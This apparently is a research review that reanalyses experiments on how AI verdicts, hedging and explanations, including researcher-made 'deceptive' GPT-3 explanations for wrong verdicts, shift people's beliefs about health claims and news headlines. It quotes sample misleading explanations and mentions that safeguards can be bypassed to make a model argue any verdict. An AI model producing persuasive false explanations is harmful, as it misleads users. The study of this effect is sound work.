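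However, other explanations would also fit these numbers. Trust was measured with a single question about the whole session, while each shift concerned one statement, and a general attitude usually correlates weakly with one specific act. If most people who read plausible explanations trusted the assistant, their trust would also vary less, which would weaken any correlation with the shifts. The trust question also came last, so some participants may have reported trust because they had noticed themselves changing their answers.

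The group that read plausible explanations saw wrong verdicts half the time, but when the researchers asked how to improve the assistant, only one person in that group criticised an explanation, calling it slightly off. In the group that saw verdicts alone, a fifth asked for explanations so that they could assess the recommendations, although this evidence suggests that explanations would have made the wrong verdicts more convincing.

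Sergeeva and colleagues call the influence of bad advice an "authority effect" of AI. Their experiment can't show that AI has any special authority, because nobody received the same messages from a doctor, a friend or an anonymous website. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, an experiment with 828 people on statements about nutrition, makes a special authority look less likely. Participants often overlooked the source, and even when they noticed it, it rarely changed how they evaluated the statement. Perhaps any confident-looking verdict on an unfamiliar health claim would have changed people's judgements about as much.

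### Whether people recognise wrong health advice

In the experiment on health statements, people followed wrong verdicts about as readily as right ones. Later results are mixed on whether this is typical. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) compared doctors' answers to medical questions with AI answers of high and low accuracy. Participants could not tell the AI's answers from the doctors', and they rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers.

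Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found the opposite in *But it sounded confident*, where participants' judgements did depend on whether the chatbot was right. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, fifteen short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and feverish children. On average, 75% of participants agreed that the accurate advice was accurate, and 23% said this of the inaccurate advice. Trust in the inaccurate advice was two points lower on a seven-point scale. Still, more than a third of participants accepted some inaccurate advice about a headache with visual disturbance.

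The choice of material probably explains much of the disagreement. TruthfulQA consists largely of things people commonly get wrong, so participants will often share the error or not know the answer, whereas a parent may immediately recognise bad advice about a child's high fever. Denecke and Gabarron had only five inaccurate exchanges, and they judged the accuracy themselves without asking a clinician to check. They also asked what people thought of the advice and whether they would follow it, but took no rating before the advice appeared, so they couldn't tell whether people who distrusted it still became a little less certain of what they had believed before.

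Tone seems to matter less than one might expect. Denecke and Gabarron found that people thought the chatbot sounded confident whether or not its wording was tentative, and that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. Wu and colleagues, however, found that hedging with phrases such as "I'm not sure" reduced the average shift to 10.6 points out of 100, from 15.6 for a neutral tone. Emphatic wording was no more persuasive than a neutral tone, with an average shift of 13.2 points.

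More elaborate warnings didn't reliably improve the accuracy of people's answers either in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). The study gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, with an AI answer that was wrong half of the time. Some participants saw how unsure the AI was about its whole answer, some about each step in its reasoning, some about each word, and some saw no such information. They could also follow links or search the web, which nobody in the experiment on health statements was invited to do. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, and showing the uncertainty of each step made them check outside sources less.

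People might check more carefully if they stood to lose something by being wrong, but the participants in Sergeeva and colleagues' experiment had no such incentive. Wu and colleagues paid a bonus for accuracy on the factual claims, and participants still changed their judgements a lot. However, the AI always gave the correct answer to those claims, so following it was the best way to earn the bonus. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a bonus would lead people to reject a wrong verdict. Wu and colleagues also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right, some of whom may have been the most resistant to the AI's answers.

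### Who moves, and whether experts are safer

Sergeeva and colleagues found no type of person who was especially easy to influence. Across the ten statements, age, gender and education had no consistent relationship with how far people's ratings shifted. The researchers also used people's demographic details to train a random forest, a program that looks for combinations of characteristics that predict an outcome. Its predictions of who would move toward the AI's verdict were no better than assuming that everybody would. Denecke and Gabarron likewise found that trust was not significantly related to age, gender, confidence in understanding health information or earlier use of chatbots for medical advice.

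The effect of experience with AI is worth testing again, because the public has changed since 2023. In the experiment on health statements, 65% of participants had never used an AI assistant or had used one only once or twice. By March 2026, about a third of American adults reported using AI for health information or advice, according to a survey cited in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Regular users have had more chances both to catch an AI in a mistake and to get used to believing it. The experiment's result on earlier chatbot use shows no sign of a large effect from either, but with 115 people the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

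The finding that medical expertise made no difference is the weakest of these results. Only 35 of the 300 participants rated their expertise at 3 or higher on a scale from 1 to 5, and only 10 chose 4 or 5, or about three people for each of the three kinds of message. Sergeeva and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few experts to detect an effect.

AI answers influence physicians too, at least when the questions are hard. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer sixteen multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions. Twenty of the doctors had at least ten years' experience after their training. After answering each question, they saw an AI system's answer and sources and could revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the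 AI's help, the doctors changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

When dermatologists were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their correct answer 35.4% of the time. The laypeople and professionals in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled did so only 20% of the time. The tasks are too different to compare the groups fairly, but professional knowledge clearly did not fully protect the dermatologists from being misled by the AI.

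Whether the doctors kept a correct answer when the AI gave a wrong one depended heavily on what they thought of its sources. The doctors judged whether each cited source supported the AI's answer, regardless of whether they believed the answer. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the AI's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source supported it.

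The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers would seem well supported. A doctor who was already losing confidence in her answer may have read the citations more generously, so her change of mind could partly explain why the support seemed good. If apparent support did cause most of the difference, though, the dermatologists responded as the laypeople did to plausible explanations. They resisted a wrong verdict fairly well when it came without support, but gave way when it came with what looked like a good reason.

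## News headlines with honest and deceptive explanations

The experiment on health statements did not separate the effect of an error from the effect of the statement itself. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They prepared a right and a wrong verdict for every headline, each with a reason, so that different participants could see different verdicts on the same headline.

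In the study, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines on a slider from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI and could revise their answer. The AI gave 289 of them only a verdict and the other 300 a verdict with an explanation. About half of the verdicts were wrong, and everyone saw a mix of right and wrong ones. Another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements. The published paper reports the trivia results only in its tables, but an earlier version, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), discusses them.

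For the second rating, the slider started at the participant's first rating. Participants who hadn't changed their minds could leave it there, which should have prevented most of the accidental movement that makes the health results hard to interpret.

### How GPT-3 wrote the explanations

The explanations came from GPT-3, an early large language model made by OpenAI. The researchers gave it twelve sample explanations from articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, followed by a headline, and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...". They used 40 headlines, some true and some false, and generated five explanations of each kind for every headline.

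A program ranked the resulting explanations higher if they were close in meaning to the headline and repeated few words. The researchers checked the facts and logic of the top-ranked ones, then dropped some at random until roughly equal numbers were logical and illogical. This left 28 headlines, 17 true and 11 false, each with one explanation for the right verdict and one for the wrong one. The two kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

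One true headline reported that rats had besieged a Chipotle in New York, eating avocados and attacking staff. The honest explanation was that a customer had told the New York Daily News about rats on the ceiling, behind the counters and in the bags of tortilla chips. The deceptive explanation was that the story came from a British tabloid, which had relied on unnamed managers, and that no reliable outlet had reported it. A reader unfamiliar with the incident could easily find the deceptive explanation more careful.

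"Honest" and "deceptive" describe only whether the verdict is right. GPT-3 had no intent to mislead, and some of the honest explanations contain mistakes. One correctly rejects the claim that the radius is a bone in the leg, but wrongly places the femur, which is the thigh bone, at the lower end of the leg.

The selection also didn't remove every poor explanation. For a false headline about Michelle Obama filing for divorce, the deceptive explanation was a supposed quotation about Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. So the explanations were better than GPT-3's typical output but worse than a skilled propagandist's.

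### Ratings after right and wrong verdicts

Danry and colleagues report that wrong AI verdicts given without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. They report that deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Both figures for true headlines are too large because they come from a misreading of the regression.

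The regression starts from the average final rating of false headlines after a correct bare verdict, 1.68. It then adds a number for each thing that differs. Some of these numbers are interaction terms, which measure how much one effect changes when something else changes. The 1.72 is an interaction term and has to be combined with the others. For a true headline with a wrong bare verdict, the sum is 1.68 + 1.94 + 0.71 − 1.72 = 2.61. Doing the same for every combination gives these average final ratings:

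| | Right verdict, bare | Right verdict, explained | Wrong verdict, bare | Wrong verdict, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| Discernment (true minus false) | 1.94 | 2.16 | 0.22 | −0.28 |

After a wrong verdict without an explanation, people rated false headlines 0.71 points higher and true headlines 1.01 points lower than after a right one. The total loss of discernment, 1.72 points, is the sum of these two changes. Explanations widened the gap between ratings after right and wrong verdicts by 0.32 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones, which add up to the reported 0.72.

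Compared with the same wrong verdict on its own, a deceptive explanation raised ratings of false headlines from 2.39 to 2.64 and lowered ratings of true ones from 2.61 to 2.36. Each change was about 6% of the scale. Honest explanations helped a little, raising ratings of true headlines by 0.15 points and lowering ratings of false ones by 0.07.

These effects are modest, but after deceptive explanations people rated false headlines higher than true ones on average, whereas after wrong verdicts without explanations they still rated true headlines slightly higher. Most of the loss of discernment came from the wrong verdict, which on its own reduced it from 1.94 to 0.22.

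### Whether deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones

The paper's title and abstract present deceptive explanations as more persuasive than honest ones, based on how far people changed their ratings after each kind. For false headlines, the average change was 0.39 points after an honest explanation and 0.68 after a deceptive one. For true headlines, it was 0.54 and 0.94. Both differences are statistically significant. (The table labels the columns "News Headlines" and "Trivia Items", but the text and the numbers of ratings show that they are false and true headlines.)

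Danry and colleagues state that they did not preregister this comparison, meaning that they hadn't committed to it before seeing the data. It also uses the absolute change, so a move away from the AI's verdict counts as persuasion too. It measures how far people moved, whereas the paper's title claims that deceptive explanations change beliefs "more often".

A bigger problem is that most people lean toward the truth before they see any advice, so they have more room to move away from it than toward it. How much this matters depends on the average first ratings, which the paper doesn't give but which can be estimated closely from its other figures. After honest explanations, people rated false headlines at 1.61, having moved by 0.39 on average, so their average first rating was at most 2.00. After deceptive explanations, they rated them at 2.64, having moved by 0.68, so it was at least 1.96.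 The same headlines got both kinds of explanation, so the average first rating should be about the same for both, close to 1.98. For true headlines, the same reasoning puts it between 3.23 and 3.30.

These narrow ranges also mean that hardly anyone moved away from the AI's verdict, because such moves would have made the absolute changes larger without moving the averages apart. The table below compares each shift with the distance from its starting point (1.98 or 3.26) to the end of the scale matching the verdict.

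| Headline | Explanation | AI's verdict | Average shift | Available distance | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Honest | FALSE | 0.37 | 0.98 | 38% |
| False | Deceptive | TRUE | 0.66 | 3.02 | 22% |
| True | Honest | TRUE | 0.51 | 1.74 | 29% |
| True | Deceptive | FALSE | 0.90 | 2.26 | 40% |

For false headlines, the deceptive explanations moved people nearly twice as many points as the honest ones, but people had three times as far to go, so the honest explanations moved them a larger share of the possible distance. For true headlines, the deceptive explanations had the larger effect by this measure too. The share depended more on which verdict people saw than on whether it was honest. People moved about 40% of the way toward FALSE whether that verdict was right or wrong, and between 22% and 29% of the way toward TRUE, slightly further when it was right.

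An earlier pilot by the same team does not support the claim either. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest*, had 128 people rate 14 headlines before and after an explanation, and converted the ratings into accuracy scores. For true headlines, the average score was 53% at first, 84% after honest explanations and 42% after deceptive ones. For false headlines, the scores were 63%, 79% and 26%. Averaged across both kinds, honest explanations raised accuracy by about 24 points and deceptive ones lowered it by about 24.

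If the scores run from 0 to 100, people in the pilot moved 66% of the way toward a verdict of TRUE when it was right and 59% when it was wrong. They moved 45% of the way toward a verdict of FALSE when it was right and only 21% when it was wrong. TRUE was therefore the more persuasive verdict in the pilot, so the advantage of FALSE in the larger experiment may be specific to the headlines it used. Neither experiment clearly showed that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones that argued for the same verdict.

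Danry and colleagues don't discuss this problem. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be persuasive for the same reasons that false news spreads, such as novelty and emotional content. They mention a ceiling on ratings only as a possible reason why more reflective people were no better than others at resisting the AI.

Dividing by the available distance is only a rough correction. A stronger test would compare people who started equally far from the verdict they saw. This test is possible because the team has put its data and code online in the repository *mitmedialab/deceptive-AI*.

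The raw shifts still matter for assessing harm. If people mostly lean toward the truth already, wrong advice can lower their accuracy more than right advice can raise it, even when both are equally persuasive. This is a good reason to care about an AI's error rate, but it isn't evidence that a language model is better at defending falsehoods than truths.

### Trivia statements

With trivia, bare verdicts had a larger effect and explanations added almost nothing. On average, people rated false trivia statements 2.29 after a correct bare verdict and 3.48 after a wrong one. For true statements, the averages were 3.81 and 2.43. Wrong bare verdicts therefore made people believe false trivia more than true trivia, with a discernment of −1.05.

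Adding a deceptive explanation left the rating of false trivia almost unchanged, at 3.47, and lowered that of true trivia from 2.43 to 2.25. In the regression, deceptive explanations had no significant extra effect on either rating. Honest explanations also made little difference. After correct verdicts, they changed the rating of false statements from 2.29 to 2.27 and that of true statements from 3.81 to 3.90.

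In the preprint, Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less convincing about trivia because little depends on the answer and they have no personal investment in it. This is plausible, since few people have a reason to care whether a cross between a horse and a zebra is called a "hobra". People also reported knowing less about the false trivia than about the false headlines, with averages of 2.25 and 2.71 on a five-point scale. But they reported the same average knowledge of true trivia and true headlines, 2.28, and wrong verdicts without explanations still harmed their judgements of the true trivia more, so self-reported lack of knowledge can't be the whole reason.

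The trivia explanations may also have had less to add to the verdicts than the headline explanations did. One true statement was that the Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators, and the deceptive explanation was that it has only 44. That number gives a reader hardly more reason to believe the verdict than the word FALSE alone. An explanation of a news headline can mention sources, motives and events that the reader might recognise.

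Plausible explanations clearly added to the verdict's influence on judgements of the health statements, which makes these more like the headlines than the trivia. The persuasive effect of explanations therefore varies, and it seems to be smaller when people are willing to trust the AI's verdict on its own.

### Reasons that would support the verdict if they were true

Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict is right, even if the explanation is actually false. One statement was that the Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators. The explanation that it has only 44 is false but valid, because a building with 44 elevators doesn't have more than 70. The honest explanation, that it has more elevators than the Chrysler Building, is logically invalid because it could also be true of a building with 50 elevators.

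For false headlines, they found that deceptive explanations were 0.35 points less effective when invalid (p = 0.02). This is also an interaction term, and the plain difference in ratings is 0.23 points. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. They conclude that people partly notice when a reason doesn't support the verdict, and that training in logic might protect them.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 11 headlines were false, and each had only one deceptive explanation. Four of these explanations were valid and seven were invalid, so any difference in ratings between the two groups could be due to the headlines themselves. The invalid explanations went with claims such as Dick Cheney's hanging at Guantánamo Bay and Anthony Fauci's Nobel Peace Prize, while one of the valid explanations went with the claim that Elon Musk had offered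 to buy Facebook and delete it. People may have found the Musk claim easier to believe to begin with. The analysis didn't allow for this because it used final ratings instead of changes in ratings.

Some of the classifications are also debatable. For the headline that Putin had bombed a villa in Ukraine owned by Biden, the deceptive explanation was that bombs had hit a highway near the village where Biden has a villa. The researchers counted this as valid, but bombs can hit a road without hitting a nearby house.

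The analysis also seems to contain a mistake. According to the text, it covered only ratings that people made after an explanation, of which there were 6,000, but the table lists 11,780, the total for both groups. The table also gives false headlines an average rating of 2.58 after valid deceptive explanations and 2.35 after invalid ones. The average for both kinds together should fall between those numbers, but the main regression puts it at 2.64. Most likely, the analysis included the bare verdicts and treated them as valid explanations.

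If so, the real difference between valid and invalid explanations was larger than reported. With headlines rated 2.35 on average after invalid explanations, the four with valid explanations must have averaged a little over 3 to bring the overall average to 2.64. The invalid explanations would also have been no more persuasive than a wrong verdict with no explanation, after which false headlines were rated 2.39. This agrees with the health experiment, where implausible explanations had about the same effect as no explanation. But the comparison uses the same eleven headlines, so some of the difference must still come from how believable the headlines were.

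The preprint includes a related analysis of changes in rating, which depends less on how believable each headline was at the start. The researchers had GPT-4, a later model, estimate how likely the public was to think that each deceptive explanation supported its verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1. For false headlines, the change in belief was 1.26 points greater at the top of this scale than at the bottom. For true headlines, Danry and colleagues report an effect of −1.36, but this is again an interaction term, which has to be added to the 1.26. The effect for true headlines is therefore −0.10, which is close to zero. GPT-4's estimates may differ from what the participants thought.

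So an explanation's logical validity seems to matter when the AI argues that a false headline is true, and much less when it argues that a true headline is false. This may be because an explanation can raise doubts without proving anything. For a true headline about a fall in Biden's approval ratings, the deceptive explanation was that a conservative group had paid for the poll. This explanation is invalid because the ratings could have fallen anyway, but if the group did pay for the poll, that would be a sensible reason to trust it less. Logical validity is too strict a standard for such reasons, because most good evidence makes a conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it.

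### Questions in place of explanations

The hope that logic can protect people builds on the team's earlier work. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI that turns its explanations into questions, so that readers have to work out for themselves whether a statement makes sense. According to a summary from the MIT Media Lab, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the study's 210 participants saw questions, ordinary explanations or no feedback. Those who saw questions were better than either of the other groups at recognising logically flawed statements. They also wanted more information before making up their minds.

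The ordinary explanations in that study came from an AI that was always right, so misleading explanations don't account for the better results with questions. Perhaps people tend to accept or reject a finished explanation as a whole, while a question makes them look at the step from the reason to the conclusion. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* recommends the method to designers for reducing overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and says designers should test them with their own users.

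Participants in the question study judged whether reasoning was sound rather than whether a headline was true. Someone trained to check reasoning would rightly find nothing wrong with the logic of "only 44 elevators" and would have to look up the number. The greater wish to check information may therefore be the more useful result for dealing with deceptive explanations, provided people act on it. Danry and colleagues also point out that a deceptive AI could ask misleading questions, and that these might be harder to recognise as deception than a false statement.

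### Reflection, trust and self-rated knowledge

Cognitive reflection is the tendency to stop and question the first answer that comes to mind. Psychologists measure it with short problems that have a tempting but wrong answer. Earlier research found that people who do well on these problems are better at recognising false news. Danry and colleagues gave participants three such problems and found no significant relationship between their scores and how much wrong verdicts influenced them, whether or not the AI explained them. They suggest that people may stop relying on their own reflection once an AI has given a verdict.

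That is possible, but the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit. When false headlines came with bare verdicts, a wrong verdict affected people by 0.71 points on average. The effect was an estimated 0.10 points smaller for a person who scored one standard deviation above average, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 points smaller to 0.04 larger. For deceptive explanations, there was no estimated benefit, with similar uncertainty. A three-problem test is also a crude measure of how somebody thinks.

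People who trusted the AI more were more affected by its wrong verdicts. On false headlines, its influence was 0.81 points for people of average trust and 0.35 points higher for people one standard deviation above average. Explanations didn't change this relationship much. In the health experiment, however, trust predicted people's shifts less well when they read plausible explanations. Both studies asked about trust only at the end, so it is hard to tell whether trust was a cause or an effect of the AI's influence.

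People judging headlines may trust an AI about as much as they trust a person. In the pilot, Danry and colleagues told some participants that the explanations came from a human fact-checker and others that they came from an AI. Average accuracy was 56.1% in the first group and 57.6% in the second, and neither this difference nor the difference in trust was statistically significant. This is another reason to doubt that AI advice has special authority, although the pilot had only 128 participants.

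Danry and colleagues conclude that people who consider themselves knowledgeable about a headline "might even be more susceptible" to false ones when the AI gives a deceptive explanation, and suggest overconfidence as a reason. Their conclusion rests on a significant interaction term of 0.18 (p = 0.02), but combining it with the other terms changes its meaning. The table shows how much higher or lower people rated headlines for each standard deviation increase in self-rated knowledge.

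| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, bare | −0.11 | +0.33 |
| Wrong verdict, bare | −0.16 | +0.30 |
| Right verdict, explained | −0.18 | +0.25 |
| Wrong verdict, explained | −0.05 | +0.21 |

After deceptive explanations, people who considered themselves knowledgeable still rated false headlines slightly lower than other people did, and true ones higher. They had lost most of their advantage on false headlines, but they weren't more likely than others to be deceived. Their ratings of these headlines differed more between right and wrong verdicts, partly because their ratings after a right verdict were nearer the bottom of the scale. People rated their own knowledge, and the study didn't test what they actually knew.

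### What newer models might change

GPT-3 was the most advanced language model available to the researchers, but it is weak by current standards. Half of its deceptive explanations for headlines were logically invalid, even after selection. If invalid explanations add little to the effect of a wrong verdict, a model that nearly always gives relevant reasons should have a larger average effect than the quarter of a point found here.

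The health experiment is consistent with this, though it used different statements. Its plausible explanations, written by the later ChatGPT 3.5, added 10% of the scale, compared with 6% for the headlines. Better models should also produce fewer of the inconsistencies that made people less willing to accept wrong answers in the experiment with the AI called Theta, which would remove one of the few warning signs readers seem to notice.

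Newer models also make fewer mistakes, so people who ask them ordinary questions should see fewer wrong verdicts than the participants here, for whom half the verdicts were wrong. This improvement protects people less when someone sets out to deceive them. Danry and colleagues note that people have repeatedly found ways around language models' safeguards, and anyone who does so can make a model argue for any verdict they choose.

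## Political headlines checked by ChatGPT

In the experiments on health statements and news headlines, the AI always gave a definite verdict, and the researchers chose in advance which verdicts would be wrong. A real chatbot can also answer "I don't know." *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used all of ChatGPT's answers about 40 political headlines, including non-answers, to test whether reading them helped people tell true headlines from false ones.

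The study had 2,159 American participants, matched to the national population on age, gender, race, education and party. They all saw the same 40 real headlines, half true and half false. Each half had equal numbers of headlines favouring Democrats and Republicans. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would consider sharing it online. The researchers asked each group only one of these questions because thinking about truth can change what people are willing to share.

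The belief group and the sharing group each had four conditions. Some people saw only the headlines, some saw ChatGPT's fact-check beneath every headline, some could choose to see it, and some saw human-written fact-checks. Everyone answered yes or no once per headline, so the experiment compared answers between groups.

### ChatGPT's own record

On 25 January 2023, the researchers asked ChatGPT, which then ran on a version of GPT-3.5, whether each headline was likely to be true. Three researchers independently classified each reply as "true", "unsure" or "false", and they used the majority classification. By this measure, ChatGPT rated 18 of the 20 false headlines as "false" (90%) and the other two as "unsure". It did much worse with the true headlines, rating 3 as "true" (15%), 13 as "unsure" (65%) and 4 as "false" (20%).

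The dates of the headlines probably explain much of this difference. The true ones came from August and September 2022, but the model's knowledge ended in 2021. The false ones were mostly older, and many were satire that ChatGPT could reject without recent news, such as a headline saying that Donald Trump was threatening to sue the Founding Fathers. When the headline was Trump's real pledge to pardon some of the Capitol rioters, ChatGPT replied that as of 2021 he had made no recent statement about such pardons, and the researchers counted this reply as "false". DeVerna and colleagues call this the "breaking news problem".

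A later test suggests that ChatGPT did well on false headlines partly because it tended to label headlines false whether or not they were. In 2024 the researchers made GPT-3.5 answer only "true" or "false". It again labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but it also labelled 13 of the 20 true ones false.

### Why catching falsehoods didn't help

Discernment, measured here as the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed, was about 39 percentage points in the control group and about 35 among people who saw ChatGPT's check under every headline. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 10.0 points to a gain of 0.9. This result doesn't establish that the checks made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones on average, but it makes a useful improvement very unlikely.

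The table shows where the 4.5-point difference came from. The changes in belief are from the researchers' regression, which adjusts for age and education. Each row's contribution to discernment is the change in belief multiplied by the share of the true or false headlines that received that verdict. The sign is reversed for false headlines because believing more of them lowers discernment.

| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Share of true or false headlines | Change in belief (points) | Contribution to discernment |
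|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 15% | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| True | Unsure | 65% | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True | False | 20% | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| False | False | 90% | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| False | Unsure | 10% | +9.8 | −1.0 |
| **Total** | | | | **−4.5** |

Belief in true headlines fell by 0.9 points (0.15 × 4.8 + 0.65 × 1.2 − 0.20 × 12.0), and belief in false ones rose by 3.6 points (0.90 × 2.9 + 0.10 × 9.8). Discernment therefore fell by 0.9 + 3.6 = 4.5 points.

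The biggest loss of discernment comes from the row where ChatGPT correctly called false headlines false. Those 18 verdicts could help only by making people believe the headlines less, but people believed them 2.9 points more. That rise may well be chance. The supplement gives its standard error as 3.0 points in one table and 1.0 in another, and the larger figure is more believable because it allows for the same person answering many questions. Even if the true change in that row was zero, discernment would still have fallen by 1.9 points.

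ChatGPT's verdicts did the clearest damage on the four true headlines it called false. In the raw data, people who saw the verdicts believed these headlines 12.75 points less often than the control group did, with a confidence interval from 6.9 to 18.7. Danry and colleagues found the same kind of harm with explanations from GPT-3. In the ChatGPT study, mistakes on a fifth of the true headlines outweighed the small gains on all the others.

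The small effect of the correct "false" verdicts is harder to explain, since such verdicts did lower belief in Danry and colleagues' experiment. The yes-or-no question partly explains it, because someone who already disbelieved a headline could not show that ChatGPT had made her more certain. But the regression implies that the control group believed roughly 30% of the false headlines, so belief still had room to fall.

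Some of those "Yes" answers may not have reflected beliefs. As an attention check, the researchers told participants to answer "Yes" when they saw a made-up headline saying that the sky is yellow. In every group with a recorded failure rate, at least half of the participants failed, and the researchers excluded them. But someone who clicked "Yes" to everything would have passed. There may have been many such people left in the sample, and no fact-check could have lowered their apparent belief in false headlines.

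Average discernment in sharing hardly changed either, falling by 0.4 points. People were 11.1 points more willing to share the true headlines that ChatGPT confirmed, but also 9.8 points more willing to share the false ones it was unsure about.

### "Unsure" as a kind of verdict

People who saw an "unsure" reply from ChatGPT beneath a false headline believed the headline 9.1 percentage points more often than the control group did, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 16.4. DeVerna and colleagues did not test what caused the difference.

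ChatGPT rejected most of the outlandish headlines, so readers may take the lack of a rejection as a mild endorsement. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and three co-authors described a similar "implied truth effect", in which people rate headlines without warnings as more accurate when some false headlines carry warnings.

Reading "unsure" as "probably true" would have been a good strategy with these 40 headlines, because 13 of the 15 that got an "unsure" reply were true. Someone who disbelieved every headline ChatGPT called false and believed the rest would have been right about 34 of the 40 (85%), compared with about 70% for the control group. The participants had no way to discover this pattern, and the strategy would fail on a set in which the false headlines were as recent and ordinary as the true ones.

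This explanation implies that an "unsure" verdict should also have raised belief in true headlines, but across 13 of them it raised belief by only 1.2 points.

The wording of the replies could also have mattered. One of the two false headlines was about a Trump voter who wanted Taco Bell shut down for "being too Mexican". ChatGPT began by saying it was possible that someone with racist views might want this, which gives the reader a reason to find the story plausible. The other claimed that a group called Blacks 4 Trump had used blackface to pretend it had Black members. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't verify this and described how people would probably react if it were true. But many of its replies about true headlines also began with "It is possible", and those replies didn't have much effect.

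Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT's uncertainty makes readers less sure of their own judgements, whether they thought a headline was true or false. A reader who was sure that a headline was false may become less sure when a seemingly well-informed system can't rule it out. That would explain why belief in false headlines rose, but belief in true headlines should then have fallen, and it didn't.

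Two headlines are too few to tell which of these explanations is right, or even whether uncertainty caused the effect. Both headlines satirized Trump's supporters, and the effect might be specific to those headlines. Earlier research that DeVerna and colleagues cite also suggests the opposite effect. In one study, readers could take uncertain fact-checks to mean "false", and in another, a language model's expressions of uncertainty made people more accurate.

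Wu and colleagues found that hedging makes an AI less persuasive, but that doesn't show how an "unsure" verdict affects readers' judgements. A hedged answer still leans towards true or false, while "unsure" on its own leaves the reader to decide what it implies.

Forcing the model to choose between "true" and "false" would not have been a good remedy. In the 2024 test, GPT-3.5 classified 63% of the headlines correctly when it had to choose, and 65% when it also had to give a reason. If its forced verdicts on the true headlines had had the effects in the table, belief in those headlines would have fallen by about 6 points instead of 1. Most of this model's "unsure" verdicts replaced a wrong "false", and a wrong "false" did far more harm.

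### Fact-checks by people

Human fact-checks worked much better than ChatGPT's, increasing discernment in belief by 18.1 points and in sharing by 9.0. Almost all of the improvement came from true headlines, which people believed 15.6 points more often, while belief in false headlines stayed about the same. So the human fact-checkers were no more successful than ChatGPT at reducing belief in false headlines. They did better because they told readers that all 20 true headlines were true, whereas ChatGPT did this for three.

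Accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the human checks and ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT had been right about all 40 headlines, and its verdicts had the same effects as the correct ones in the table, belief would have risen by 4.8 points for true headlines and 2.9 for false ones, a gain in discernment of only 1.9 points. This estimate is rough, since the 4.8 comes from three headlines, one of which was a question about whether Joe Biden superfans exist. But it suggests that the way the human checks presented their verdicts also mattered.

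The human checks were easier to use than ChatGPT's. Each one opened with a plain statement that the claim was true or false. For true headlines, the next sentence said that the publisher was reputable. ChatGPT didn't have this information because the researchers hadn't given it the publisher's name. Even its "true" replies could be hard to recognise as such. When asked about a speech in which Biden warned of extremism, it answered that he had possibly made such statements, then discussed the background at length and advised checking with credible sources.

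The 18-point gain is also less certain because the two groups were tested in different years. The researchers tested the control group in March 2023, then added the human fact-checks at reviewers' request and tested them between March and June 2024, so they didn't randomly assign people between the two groups. People had also had another year to become familiar with the true events of 2022, which could have raised belief in them without any fact-check.

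The comparison also doesn't show that people trust a human fact-checker more than an AI, because the researchers told one group that its fact-checks came from ChatGPT but didn't tell the other group that people had written theirs.

The experiment used a version of ChatGPT 3.5 that is no longer available. Its accuracy on these headlines is a poor guide to how often a current chatbot would be right, especially one that can search the news. The average effect on discernment depends directly on that accuracy, as does much of the advantage of the human checks, so neither figure should be applied to newer systems. A 2026 study of live chatbots reached a different result.

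The fall in belief after a wrong "false" verdict depends less on the model's accuracy, because it measures how readers respond to the mistake. A more accurate model would make fewer such mistakes, but these data provide no evidence that readers would be better at resisting those that remain. It is less clear whether the weak effect of ChatGPT's correct verdicts depends on the model. A clearer model would do better if ChatGPT's long, cautious replies caused the weak effect, but if the cause was participants' inattention, we can learn little about any model from this result.

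### People who chose to look

When the fact-checks were optional, people in the belief group opened an average of 21.6 out of 40. Across the belief and sharing groups, about half of people opened nearly all of the checks (36.7 on average), while the other half opened only 7.5 on average. People opened the checks about as often for true headlines as for false ones. Having the option barely changed discernment, which was 0.3 points lower than in the control group.

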